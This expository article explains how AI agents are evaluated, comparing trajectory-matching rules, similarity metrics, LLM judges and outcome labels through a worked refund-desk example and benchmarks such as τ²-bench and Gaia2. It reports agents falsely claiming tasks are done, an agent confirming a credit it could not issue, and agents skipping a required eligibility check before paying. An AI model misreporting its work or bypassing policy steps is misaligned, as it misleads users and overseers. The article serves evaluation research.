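# Evaluating AI agents by trajectory comparison and by labelled outcomes

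## Runs, reference runs and outcome labels

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools and given a goal. The model reads a request, calls a tool (a database lookup, a file edit, a payment), reads the result, and continues this way until it replies. Evaluators have two main ways to score a run: they can compare the agent's steps with those of a run they already trust, or they can check the outcome against a recorded label of success, failure or harm. The two methods sometimes give opposite verdicts on the same run, and which one to trust depends on what the evaluator wanted to know.

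### What a run leaves behind

A chat model only produces text. Some of an agent's text consists of tool calls, which a surrounding program executes. Each call has a name and arguments, for instance `issue_refund` with an order number and an amount, and each returns a result: a customer record, a confirmation, an error. The ordered record of messages, calls, arguments and results is the run's trajectory; "trace" and "transcript" usually mean the same thing. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, writes it as

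$$\tau = (g, s_0, \dots, s_{T-1}, a), \qquad s_t = (h_t, c_t, o_t)$$

where $g$ is the goal, $a$ the final reply, and each step $s_t$ holds the model's written thought $h_t$, a tool call $c_t$ and the observation $o_t$ that the call returned.

Read actions are calls that only retrieve information. Write actions change the environment, for example by cancelling a booking, moving money or deleting a file. The final state is the condition of the environment (database, files, accounts) when the run ends. Only write actions can alter it, so two agents that make the same writes in the same order reach the same final state, even if their read actions differ.

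An evaluator can inspect the trajectory, the final reply or the final state, and the three need not agree. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the database holds a reservation. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 runs on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 (35.6%) ended with a message claiming that the task was done. Advani classified the messages by text patterns, and human readers agreed with the classification on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

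The agent's reply can also be false even when the final state shows nothing wrong. In one task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, but no available tool can issue credits. No credit will exist whatever the agent writes, so checking the credit records cannot distinguish an honest reply from a false confirmation.

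### A refund desk

Mohammadi's experiments use a simulated support desk for an online retailer. A simplified version of it has six calls:

| Letter | Call | What it does | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | `get_customer` | fetches the customer's record | read |
| L | `lookup_order` | fetches the order | read |
| P | `get_policy` | fetches the refund policy for the item | read |
| E | `check_eligibility` | returns whether a refund is due, and how much | read |
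| R | `issue_refund` | pays the money back | write |
| Y | `reply` | sends the closing message | message only |

The single ordering rule is that E must come before R. (Mohammadi's own procedure is stricter, and has a seventh call for passing a case to a human.)

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on an €80 order that does qualify for the full amount, and a trusted agent handles the request as C L P E R Y. This trajectory can serve as a reference run, which is a trajectory that evaluators know or assume to be correct and compare other runs against. A trajectory score is any number or verdict computed from how closely a run matches one or more reference runs. Some scoring formulas require an exact match, while others give partial credit.

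Suppose an agent follows the path C L P R Y, refunding €80 without checking eligibility. The order happens to qualify, so the customer receives the right sum, the database ends up identical to the trusted agent's, and the reply can be the same word for word. The path is still forbidden, and skipping the check on an order that did not qualify would pay out money wrongly. Nothing in the software prevents this. Mohammadi deliberately built the refund tool to accept unchecked refunds because a real payments interface would accept them too.

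Another agent's run is L C E P L R Y. It looks up the order first, checks eligibility before reading the policy, looks up the order again and then refunds €80. This is a bit clumsy, but E comes before R and the amount is correct. A third agent's run is C L P E Y. It tells the customer that the refund is on its way but never issues it.

The agent that skipped the check and the agent that skipped the refund each made one call fewer than the reference run. The clumsy agent did nothing wrong, but its run differs from the reference in several places. Any score that counts differences between call sequences without accounting for which ones matter will rank these three runs badly.

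An outcome label is a recorded verdict on what a run brought about, such as "task solved", "policy broken" or "data leaked". The procedure that assigns the verdict is called the oracle, a term from software testing. It may be a test suite, a database comparison or a human annotator. The obvious oracle for the refund desk compares the final database with the expected one, which contains a single refund of €80. It passes C L P R Y and L C E P L R Y and fails C L P E Y. If the evaluator adds a rule that checks that E comes before R, C L P R Y carries two labels, "task solved" and "policy broken", and both are true. For this reason, Im (2026) had annotators label 120 customer-service runs on separate axes in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*. By the final labels, 68 runs handled the task correctly and 83 complied with policy.

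References and labels sometimes come from the same material. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of τ²-bench, annotates each task with the write actions a correct agent would make. Executing those actions produces a goal database. A run passes if its final database is identical to the goal and its messages contain the information the customer asked for. The annotated actions are a kind of reference, but the benchmark compares the resulting states, so the agent may read and converse as it likes. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) concludes that many different trajectories may be correct, as long as they reach the target state.

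### Two questions and the people who ask them

The question "Did it act like a good run?" matters mostly to developers. After rewriting a prompt or changing the model, they want to know whether the agent still behaves as it did before. Checking this is called regression testing, and in its guide Anthropic expects a regression suite to pass nearly 100% of the time. OpenAI's *Trace grading* recommends grading traces to spot regressions and confirm improvements, and LangChain, a maker of agent-building software, supplies evaluators that match a run against a reference trajectory. An earlier good run is a natural reference here, since a developer may want to look at a change in behaviour even if it turns out to be harmless. However, Anthropic advises against tests that require particular tool calls in a particular order, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers had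 not thought of.

Benchmark builders ask whether an agent brought about the right result, because they have to compare agents from different makers, which will take different routes through the same task. Yao and colleagues wrote each of their tasks so that only one final database was possible under the policy and the customer's wishes, which let them replace human judgment with a database comparison. They acknowledged that passing this comparison may be necessary but not sufficient for success, since an agent might process a return without first getting the customer confirmation that the policy requires.

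Safety and security assessors also need to know whether the agent broke a rule on the way to a good result. ICLR Blogposts' *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Agent Evaluation* describes a metric called Completion under Policy, which gives credit for a finished task only if the agent violated no policy. *GroundEval* (2026) extends trajectory evaluation to matters such as access control. A security assessor ultimately wants to establish a security property, which is a condition that must hold whatever an attacker with stated powers does. At the refund desk, the property might be that no customer can get money for somebody else's order, whatever they type into the chat. This is harder to establish than any score on the runs already collected, because it also covers runs nobody has seen yet.

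### Counting the errors

Given a trusted label for every run, an evaluator can count how often a score gets things wrong. A false pass is a bad run scored as good, and a false fail is a good run scored as bad. Mohammadi took correct refund-desk runs and edited one fault into each of 300 copies, alongside 100 clean runs. An LLM judge (a language model prompted to read a run, or part of it, and return a verdict) then saw only the customer's request and the agent's reply:

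| | Judge: bad | Judge: good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 184 | 116 (false passes) | 300 |
| Good runs | 33 (false fails) | 67 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of bad runs that the judge scores as bad, here 184/300 or 61%. Specificity is the share of good runs that it scores as good, here 67%. Papers that treat success as the thing to detect swap the two names. Im reports that an LLM judge had a false-pass rate of 39.9% on task correctness. This is a share of all runs, so it can't be compared directly with the 116 in 300 above, which is a share of bad runs only. About 43% of Im's runs were bad by the human labels, so the judge passed roughly nine in ten of the bad ones.

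The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common bad runs are, even though sensitivity and specificity don't depend on it. Mohammadi calculates that if faults made up 5% of traffic, only 9% of this judge's alarms would be real.

Many measures return a score instead of a pass-or-fail verdict, so their error counts depend on where the evaluator sets the pass mark. AUROC doesn't require a pass mark. It is the probability that a random good run scores higher than a random bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If three good runs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and two bad runs score 0.7 and 0.4, the good run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. For a pass-or-fail verdict, with ties counted as half, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.64 for the judge in the table.

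Raw agreement is the most tempting figure and the easiest to misread. The judge in the table agrees with the true labels on 251 of 400 runs, or 63%. A rule that called every run bad would do better, at 75%, because three quarters of the runs are bad. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, sets it out,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

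where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if two raters kept their overall rates of "good" and "bad" but assigned them independently. The judge called 54% of runs bad and 75% were bad, so $p_e = 0.54 \times 0.75 + 0.46 \times 0.25 \approx 0.52$ and $\kappa \approx 0.22$. The rule that condemns everything gets exactly 0. It is not a straw man, either: a smaller model that Mohammadi tried as a judge flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one.

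Caban (2026) points out in *Measurement Without Validity* that kappa fits only designs in which the same two raters score every item, and that panels with changing members or missing ratings need other statistics. Kappa can also be low despite high raw agreement when one category dominates. Some correction for chance is still better than none, but 26 of the 55 agent-evaluation papers in Caban's survey report none.

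### Reliability and construct validity

A measure is reliable if it gives the same answer twice, whether one judge reads a run again or two people label it separately. Its construct validity is the degree to which it captures what it is said to measure. The idea of construct validity comes from psychology. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that researchers in that field use noisy, underspecified survey questions to study traits they cannot observe directly.

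In Im's experiment, an LLM judge read each of 2,160 τ²-bench runs twice and returned the same verdict 98.2% of the time. Its verdicts matched the benchmark's own scoring, which is based on the final state, on only 56.2% of runs. Random variation in the judge's verdicts cannot explain a gap that large, so the judge was consistently measuring something different from the benchmark. These two percentages alone do not show which was closer to the truth.

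A database comparison is an extreme case because, by construction, it always gives the same run the same result. At the refund desk, it will pass C L P R Y every time. Caban notes that a benchmark scored by one deterministic rule has no second rater, so agreement between raters is undefined. Even when there are several raters, their agreement does not make a measure sound if they all look at the same distorted evidence.

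Whether a score is valid also depends on the claim it is used to support. The refund-desk database check is a good measure of whether the customer received the right sum, but it is useless for judging whether the agent followed procedure. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) writes the requirement for tool-calling benchmarks as $\mathcal{E}(\tau) = \mathcal{H}(\tau)$, meaning that the evaluator's verdict on a trajectory should equal an expert's verdict after reading the whole trace. Auditors can count how often the two verdicts differ, but that count is useful only if the expert's verdicts are reliable. Im's two annotators, working independently, agreed on task correctness for 84.2% of runs, with a kappa of 0.69, but on policy compliance for only 65.0%. After they settled on a common criterion and relabelled the runs for compliance, raw agreement rose to 74.2%. Kappa stayed at about 0.31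 because both had become more willing to answer "compliant", which raised the agreement expected by chance. Since two people with the same policy document could not reliably agree on whether an agent had obeyed it, an automatic score that disagrees with their compliance labels is not necessarily wrong.

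## Scoring a run against a single reference run

The simplest trajectory score is a match rule, which compares a run with one reference run and returns a pass or a fail. Most toolkits for building agents include several match rules, which differ in whether the agent may call its tools in a different order from the reference run and whether it may make more or fewer calls.

The refund desk shows how much these differences matter. The reference run is again C L P E R Y, where E is the eligibility check and R the refund. Three of the four runs to score against it are the earlier ones, and run F is new (C and E already stand for calls, so the runs are A, B, D and F):

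- Run A: C L P R Y (no eligibility check)
- Run B: L C E P L R Y (clumsy but correct)
- Run D: C L P E Y (no refund)
- Run F: C L P R E Y (pays first and checks eligibility afterwards)

Only run B is good.

### Match rules

*Evaluation Criteria*, from Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), defines three match rules. `EXACT` requires exactly the same calls in the same order as the reference run. `IN_ORDER` requires every reference call to appear in the reference order, but allows other calls in between. `ANY_ORDER` requires every reference call to appear in any order, and also allows extra calls. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* gives the same three definitions for a separate evaluation service.

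LangChain's *How to evaluate your agent with trajectory evaluations* lists four modes. In `strict` mode, the run must contain the same messages and tool calls as the reference, in the same order, though the wording of the messages may differ. In `unordered` mode, the run must make the same tool calls, but in any order. In `superset` mode, it must make at least the reference calls, which is the same as ADK's any-order rule. In `subset` mode, it may make only calls that appear in the reference.

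Assuming for now that the arguments always match, the four runs fare as follows:

| Rule | A: no check | B: clumsy | D: no refund | F: late check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact, strict | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| in-order | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| any-order, superset | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| unordered | fail | depends on repeats | fail | pass |
| subset | pass | depends on repeats | pass | pass |
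| *correct verdict* | *fail* | *pass* | *fail* | *fail* |

No rule scores all four runs correctly. Exact and in-order matching reject all of them, including the good run. Any-order matching separates run A from run B, but only because the fault in run A is a missing call. It can't detect the fault in run F, which breaks the same policy by making the calls in the wrong order. Subset matching is meant to catch agents that make extra calls, so it passes agents that leave calls out, even an agent that calls no tools.

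The rules that allow extra calls also fail to distinguish an extra read from an extra write. The run C L P E R R Y pays the customer twice, yet it passes in-order, any-order and superset matching.

Much of this trouble comes from using the whole trusted run as the reference. ADK recommends in-order matching for cases where "certain key tool calls" must occur in a specific order, so an evaluator can list only those calls. With the two-call reference E R, in-order matching correctly passes run B and fails A, D and F, but it still passes the double refund. Such a reference is a short statement of policy, and someone has to know the policy to write it. Alternatively, an evaluator can build the reference from several good runs.

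A match rule can also test that an agent avoids a particular call. The documentation for the LangChain library for Elixir suggests using a reference that contains only a dangerous call, such as `delete_all`, and asserting that the run does *not* match it in superset mode. The test then fails whenever the agent makes that call.

### Repeated calls and averaged turns

Run B looks up the order twice, and toolkits handle the repeat differently. ADK's any-order rule requires only that each expected call be present, so the second lookup does not count against the run. The Elixir library's `unordered` mode requires the same number of calls, so run B would fail. LangChain's documentation for its Python package does not specify how `unordered` and `subset` treat repeated calls. A team using either of these modes should first test it on a run with a repeated call.

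Averaging can also hide a failure. ADK applies its rule to each turn of a conversation, scores the turn 1 or 0, and reports the mean. Google's *Evaluating Agents with ADK*, a tutorial on testing a customer-service agent, sets the pass mark for this mean at 0.8. In a five-turn conversation, the agent could match the reference on four turns, depart from it on the turn where it pays the refund, and still pass.

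### Comparing arguments

An evaluator that compares only tool names misses differences in the arguments. For example, an agent calls the same tool to refund €800 as to refund €80. In Google Cloud's sample data, the reference run switches off `device_2` and the agent's run switches off `device_3`, which such an evaluator would score as a perfect match.

ADK and LangChain both require equal arguments by default, which causes the opposite problem. At the refund desk, the text of the closing message is an argument of `reply`, so one changed word would fail a run that otherwise matched the reference. In March 2026 abhinavmaddineni, an ADK contributor, proposed an option to ignore arguments, citing generated search queries, timestamps and small formatting differences as common causes of false fails.

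Ignoring every argument would let the €800 refund through, so it makes more sense to set the comparison separately for each tool, which LangChain's *AgentEvals* supports. Its general setting can be `exact` (the default), `ignore`, `subset` or `superset`. The last two accept a call whose arguments are a subset or superset of those in the reference call. A developer can override this setting for any tool with a different mode, a list of fields that must match, or a custom function. The documentation's example is a function that treats "san francisco" and "San Francisco" as the same city. For the refund desk, a sensible configuration would require the exact order number and amount for `issue_refund` and ignore the text of `reply`.

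Other toolkits differ in how strictly they match a run to the reference. AWS's AgentCore service uses a list of tool names, without arguments, as the expected trajectory. UiPath lets developers choose between all-or-nothing scoring and proportional scoring, where two matching calls out of three earn about 0.66. Apple's *ArgumentMatcher* can require an exact value, the presence of a field, a range or a text pattern, or it can use a language model to compare meanings.

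Pydantic's *Agentic Evaluators* describes a toolkit that uses one evaluator to compare sequences of tool names and another to inspect the arguments of a single call. By default, the second evaluator checks only the first call to the named tool. If an agent refunded the right order and then refunded another customer's, it would pass this check unless the developer had changed that setting.

### Graded similarity

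Google Cloud provides two scores that give partial credit instead of a pass or a fail. Precision is the share of the run's calls that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference calls that also appear in the run. Run A has a precision of 5/5 and a recall of 5/6, while run B has 7/7 and 6/6. Precision counts every repeat of an expected call as correct, so an agent that looked up the same order fifty times would keep a precision of 1.

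The F1 score combines precision $p$ and recall $r$ in one number, $2pr/(p+r)$, which is high only if both are high. Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, trained small models on machine-generated tool-use traces and compared the models' runs with reference traces. One of their measures is tool-set F1, which treats each run as a set and so disregards order and repetition. If $S$ is the set of distinct calls in the run and $S^*$ the set in the reference,

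$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|S \cap S^*|}{|S| + |S^*|}$$

This gives 10/11, or 0.91, for run A and 1 for run B.

To take account of order, Ouajdi and colleagues use the longest common subsequence (LCS). This is the longest list of calls that occurs in both runs in the same order, though not necessarily without gaps. They divide its length by the length of the longer run. For a run $x$ and a reference $y$,

$$\text{sim}_{\text{LCS}}(x, y) = \frac{\text{LCS}(x,y)}{\max(|x|,|y|)}$$

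Run A shares the subsequence C L P R Y with the reference, so its score is 5/6, or 0.83. Run B is seven calls long and shares at most four of them in order with the reference, for example C E R Y, so its score is 4/7, or 0.57.

Edit similarity starts from the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, apply it to repeated runs of the same agent, to see how consistently the agent behaves. The formula for a pair of runs is

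$$\text{sim}_{\text{edit}}(x, y) = 1 - \frac{\text{ED}(x,y)}{\max(|x|,|y|)}$$

where ED is the Levenshtein distance. Deleting E turns the reference into run A, which therefore gets 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. Three edits turn the reference into run B: put an L in front, replace the original L with E, and replace the original E with L. That gives 1 − 3/7 = 0.57.

Prefix match measures how far a run follows the reference before it first deviates. Run A follows it for three of six steps. Run B deviates immediately because it looks up the order before fetching the customer.

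| Measure | A: no check | B: clumsy | D: no refund | F: late check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| recall | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| tool-set F1 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| LCS over longer run | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| edit similarity | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| prefix match, unweighted | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

All three measures that take account of order rank run B, the only good run, last. Any threshold low enough to accept run B therefore also accepts the three bad runs.

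These measures don't always score the violating run higher. If the harmless run's only deviation had been reading the policy twice (C L P P E R Y), its LCS similarity would be 6/7, or 0.86, slightly above run A's. If the agent had also looked up the order before fetching the customer (L C P P E R Y), the score would fall to 5/7, or 0.71, below run A's. The ranking depends on how many harmless deviations the good run contains, because each one lowers the score about as much as skipping a safety check. Leaving out any one of the six reference calls gives an LCS and edit similarity of 0.83, whether the missing call is the eligibility check or the reading of the policy.

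Measures that ignore order rank B above A, but they also give run F a perfect score. Two others that Bouchard and Chauhan define do the same. The Jaccard similarity divides the number of distinct calls that occur in both runs by the number that occur in either. A scores 0.83 and B scores 1. The other measure uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, to compare how often each call occurs as a share of the run. A scores 0.91 and B scores 0.99. Run F scores 1 on both measures because it makes exactly the reference calls, once each.

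Toolkits can also score the same run differently under settings with the same name. Pydantic's sequence evaluator has `exact`, `in_order` and `any_order` modes, like ADK's, but the last two return F1 scores instead of verdicts. In `in_order` mode, precision is the LCS length divided by the length of the run, and recall is the LCS length divided by the length of the reference. Run A gets 0 under ADK's in-order rule and 0.91 under Pydantic's. Pydantic's `any_order` mode instead counts the calls that the run and the reference share, with repeats counted separately. Switching from `in_order` to `any_order` moves run B ahead of run A, because B's score rises from 0.62 to 0.92 while A's stays at 0.91.

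A different approach is to compare meanings instead of symbols. An embedding model converts a text into a vector $u$ (a long list of numbers), placing texts with similar meanings close together. An evaluator can write out two runs as text, embed both and take the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

Comparing embeddings of the two runs could recognise that two differently named search tools do similar jobs, which the other measures can't. However, the score depends on the embedding model and on how the evaluator writes out the run, so it can't be calculated from the call letters. One missing eligibility check also may not move the vector far, since most of the text would be unchanged.

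### Dynamic time warping and its origin in navigation

In vision-and-language navigation, an agent receives an instruction in ordinary language and has to follow it through a real or simulated building. Early measures mainly checked whether the agent arrived. *Masked Path Modeling for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2023) describes the usual success criterion as stopping within three metres of the target, and points out that such measures ignore the path taken. An agent could reach the right room by a route that had nothing to do with its instructions, so researchers had good reason to score the path.

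In 2019 Jain and colleagues proposed a measure of path fidelity called coverage weighted by length score. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2022), a survey, describes it as the product of how much of the reference path the agent covered and a score for the length of the agent's path. *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping* (2019) adapted an older technique for comparing sequences that unfold at different speeds.

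Dynamic time warping (DTW) pairs up the points of two paths from start to finish. It can't go backwards along either path, but it may pair one point with several consecutive points on the other. Each pair costs the distance between its points, and DTW takes the cheapest complete pairing. For a reference path $R$ and an agent's path $Q$,

$$\text{DTW}(R,Q) = \min_{M} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} \gamma(r_i, q_j)$$

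where $M$ ranges over the permitted pairings and $\gamma$ is the distance. The normalised version rescales the total to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\text{nDTW}(R,Q) = \exp\left(-\frac{\text{DTW}(R,Q)}{|R|\, d_{\text{th}}}\right)$$

Here $|R|$ is the number of points in the reference path and $d_{\text{th}}$ is the distance from the goal that still counts as success. Success-weighted DTW (SDTW) keeps the result if the agent ended within $d_{\text{th}}$ of the goal and sets it to 0 otherwise. *BabyWalk* (2020) cites a finding that SDTW agreed best with human preferences among the navigation measures. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still includes both versions among its metrics.

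DTW works well for navigation for two reasons. The instruction describes the route, so an agent that leaves the reference path has usually departed from what the user asked for. The distance between two points is also physical, so a path that runs half a metre to one side is penalised only slightly. By contrast, a customer who wants a refund doesn't specify the tool calls, and there is no natural distance between reading a policy and paying out money.

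An evaluator can still make up a distance between calls, such as 0 for identical calls and 1 for different ones, and set $d_{\text{th}} = 1$. Run A then has a DTW cost of 1, because the reference's E has to pair with a neighbouring call, and its nDTW is $e^{-1/6}$, or 0.85. Run B has a cost of 3 and an nDTW of $e^{-3/6}$, or 0.61. Immediate repeats add nothing to the cost, since one point can pair with several, so C L P P E R Y scores 1. That is an improvement on LCS and edit similarity, but run A still scores higher than run B.

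Weighting by success helps with only one of the two faults. Run D falls from 0.85 to 0 because no refund reached the customer. Run A keeps its 0.85 because its final state is correct.

### What single-reference scores are good for

LangChain recommends match rules for well-defined workflows where the developer knows the expected behaviour, and describes them as deterministic, fast and cheap because they need no further calls to a language model. ADK lists regression testing and validating fixed workflows among the main uses. These recommendations seem right. If an agent must authenticate a user, validate a form and file it, in that order, a departure from the reference is worth a developer's attention even before anyone knows whether it did harm. A match rule can check thousands of such runs after every change to a prompt.

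Scoring against a reference run requires a reference for every input, which rules out most live monitoring. Classmethod's *I tried the batch evaluation (Preview) of AgentCore Evaluations* explains that AWS's trajectory evaluators can't score production traffic as it arrives, because nobody can prepare the correct answers in advance. Even in prepared tests, an agent's habits can cause many false failures. A guide to ADK on skills.sh warns that models often take extra actions that nobody requested, such as running a web search after saving a user's preferences. Exact matching, ADK's default, fails every such run.

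IBM's evaluation framework for agents counts a trajectory as successful only if the agent makes all the required calls in the correct order with the expected parameters, and then gives the user a good summary. Success therefore depends partly on matching the reference, so run B at the refund desk would count as a failure. Strands Agents instead gives an LLM judge the exact, in-order and any-order checks as helper tools, and the judge decides the final score.

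Apart from the comparison of arguments, two decisions by the evaluator largely determine what a single-reference score measures. One is how much each step counts. Most of the measures above weight all calls equally, but Ouajdi and colleagues weight the steps in their prefix match harmonically, which presumably means that step $i$ has weight $1/i$. Run A would then score 0.75 instead of 0.50. At the refund desk, this scheme gives the most weight to the first step, fetching the customer's record, and a quarter as much to the eligibility check in fourth place. An evaluator who cared about the money could instead compute recall with a weight of 5 for E and R and 1 for the other calls. Run A would fall to 9/14, or 0.64, and run B would stay at 1. But run F would also stay at 1, because recall ignores order whatever the weights are.

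The other decision is who or what writes the reference. Ouajdi and colleagues used software to assemble chains of compatible tool calls and execute them, then kept the 2,587 that ran successfully as references. Language models then wrote three user requests for each chain, one of them deliberately vague. The reference is therefore certain to run, but the request may have other solutions, so the researchers report agreement with the reference separately from the quality of the answers.

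Google's tutorial uses a more common method, in which a developer chats with the agent and saves a session that looks right as the expected behaviour. The alternative is to curate a set of tests by hand. The tutorial's Chinese edition, *使用 ADK 評估代理*, tells the developer to inspect the trace as well as the reply before saving. It gives the example of an agent that states a refund amount without having called the database, and calls this a "lucky hallucination". A mistake that is saved becomes the standard for later runs. If a developer at the refund desk had saved run A, every later agent that skipped the eligibility check in the same way would get full marks, and an agent that performed the check would fail an exact match.

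## References that allow more than one correct path

Even a reference run without mistakes shows only one way to do a task, and most tasks have several, so a run can differ greatly from the reference and still be correct. Gaboardi dos Santos, Khadraoui and colleagues (2026), in *ALRM*, met this problem when they tested language models that control a simulated robot arm. Their example is "Move all objects to the basket", where any order will do. Their kitchen scene has three objects to move (a spoon, a spatula and a can of Coke), so there are six correct orders. If the reference contains one of them and a faultless agent picks its order at random, exact and in-order matching will fail it five times out of six.

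Ignoring order would not solve this, because order matters in some of the benchmark's other tasks, such as moving a metal box first and then a wooden one. Gaboardi dos Santos and colleagues decided that comparing runs with a single correct sequence would be misleading, so they used three LLM judges, which saw the reference sequence but could accept a different one. *DynSTEER* (2026) raises the same objection to most trajectory evaluators, which rely on a single reference path and so penalise legitimate strategies that depart from it.

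The objection is that a run can differ from the reference without being wrong. Designers of evaluators have tried to address this by making the reference describe a set of acceptable runs. Some merge several good runs into one graph. Others compare only write actions, or list a few events that must or must not happen.

### Merging several passing runs

Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026), in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, build a reference from two to ten runs known to be correct. Their agent operates a computer through its screen. In one example, it opens the code editor VS Code and searches for some text. Depending on how fast the machine is, a loading screen may appear after the launch. Requiring an exact match with a run that had a loading screen would fail a run that had none.

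The method first turns each run into a prefix tree acceptor, a diagram whose nodes are states (here, screenshots) and whose arrows are the actions between them. Runs in the same tree share a branch until they first differ. The tree accepts only the sequences it was built from, so on its own it allows no more paths than a list of reference runs.

Sharma and colleagues allow for more than one correct path by merging states that mean the same thing. They first compare screenshots using visual measures that take little compute, such as the share of pixels that changed. If these are inconclusive, they use a language model to classify the difference between the two images as meaningful or not. A different error message counts as meaningful, but a new timestamp doesn't. After merging, the runs form a single graph whose paths can fork and rejoin.

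The next step borrows an idea from compilers. A state $d$ dominates a state $s$ if every path from the start to $s$ passes through $d$. In the VS Code example, the main window and the search dialog dominate the search results. The loading screen doesn't, since some paths go around it. The states that dominate a successful ending become the reference, and a new run has to visit them in order, with any number of other states in between. Its score is

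$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{matched states}}{\text{total reference states}} \times 100\%$$

and it passes if the coverage reaches a threshold, typically 100%, and the run ends in the right state.

The refund desk has no screenshots, but the most recent call can serve as the state. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) merge agents' runs this way in *Automata from Agent Traces*. Two good runs might be C L P E R Y and C L E R Y, the second of which skips reading the policy. Their graph forks once, after L, where a run can go to P and then E, or straight to E. Every path to the reply passes through C, L, E and R, so a new run must contain C L E R Y in that order. Run A never checks eligibility, so it has four of the five states and fails with a coverage of 80%. Runs D and F also fail. Run B is clumsy but correct, and it fails too because it doesn't look up the order between fetching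 the customer and checking eligibility.

Adding run B (L C E P L R Y) to the examples, the obvious remedy, removes the eligibility check from the reference, even though all three examples check eligibility before paying. Run B starts with an order lookup and later goes from a second lookup straight to the refund. Once both lookups count as the same state, the graph contains the path L R Y, which skips E and which no agent took. Only R and Y still dominate the ending, so run A now passes.

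Using what the three runs have in common would have been safer. All three contain C E R Y in that order, and run A doesn't. The graph lets a run skip the check because it merges a lookup made before the check with one made after it. An evaluator could keep the two lookups separate by recording in each state whether the agent has checked eligibility, but only someone who already knows the policy would think to do that. Mittal and Sharma's system, described in GitHub's *Validating agentic behavior when “correct” isn’t deterministic*, merges two states only when they are certain to be equivalent. This guards against false shortcuts, but it can leave equivalent states unmerged. Examples that should rejoin then stay on separate branches, and a new run has to follow one example almost in full.

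Sharma and colleagues tested the method on 28 runs with a custom VS Code extension. They learned the reference from three passing runs and scored the other 25, of which 11 were good and 14 bad. They simulated a product bug in 11 of the bad runs by using a machine without the extension. In the other three, the agent itself made a mistake. The method classified all 25 runs correctly but was less accurate at diagnosing the failures, identifying the right cause for 8 of the 11 product bugs and only 1 of the 3 agent errors.

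This is encouraging, but the test was small and rather easy. Zero errors in 25 independent runs would still be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 11%, and the 11 product bugs appear to be one bug repeated. The method passes any run that visits every required screen in order and ends correctly. It failed all the bad runs, so none of them can have done this. The test therefore provides no evidence about agents that do the whole task but also do some damage along the way.

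The comparison with a baseline is also hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues report that the agent's own claims of success or failure were accurate 82.2% of the time. That figure can't be a share of 25 verdicts, since 20 correct would be 80% and 21 would be 84%, so it presumably comes from a different count.

Learning from good runs alone also has a theoretical limit. Cho and colleagues cite Gold's 1967 result that positive examples are not enough to identify the set of behaviours they come from. Roughly, every good run that fits a narrow description also fits a wider one, so more good runs cannot show that a learner has generalised too far.

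Cho and colleagues built a merged reference graph from the τ²-bench runs of four models and measured replay fitness, the share of a run's steps for which the graph has an arrow. It was 1.000 for every model. Since their data include failed runs, a run's fit to this graph doesn't indicate that it succeeded. On the datasets where they checked this, however, their graphs rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of shuffled real ones. Standard tools for reconstructing business processes from logs did worse on agents' runs, often producing "flower models", which let almost any step follow any other.

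*ElderBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone agents for older users, also merges several demonstrations into a graph but applies it more strictly. An action is valid only if it matches an arrow leaving the current state, with a tolerance of 50 pixels for clicks and some leeway for typed text. *ElderBench* therefore rejects unfamiliar detours that Sharma and colleagues' method would not penalize. AgentLens, another evaluation system, also merges passing runs.

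### Comparing only the writes

Two correct runs often differ only in what the agents looked up along the way. Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), therefore allows any number of read actions and leaves them out of the comparison. It has 1,120 scenarios on a simulated phone with email, messaging, a calendar and other apps. For each scenario, human annotators recorded the smallest set of write actions that completes the task and drew arrows to show which actions depend on which.

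The program that compares a run with this graph is called the ARE verifier, after the platform on which Gaia2 runs. It works in stages:

1. It counts how often the agent used each write tool. The counts must equal those in the reference, or the run fails immediately.
2. It goes through the required writes, starting with those that depend on nothing, and looks for a matching action by the agent. The tool must be the same, and each of the agent's actions can match only one required write.
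3. It compares the arguments. Those that have to be exact, such as the identifier of the email being answered, must be equal. For free text, such as the body of a message, an LLM judge sees the task and both versions and decides whether they are equivalent.
4. It checks causality. Every write on which the matched one depends must already have a match earlier in the run. If A and B both depend only on C, then C A B and C B A both pass, and A C B fails.
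5. Some scenarios specify a delay, such as ordering a cab if nobody has replied after three minutes. Here the agent's action may come up to about 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

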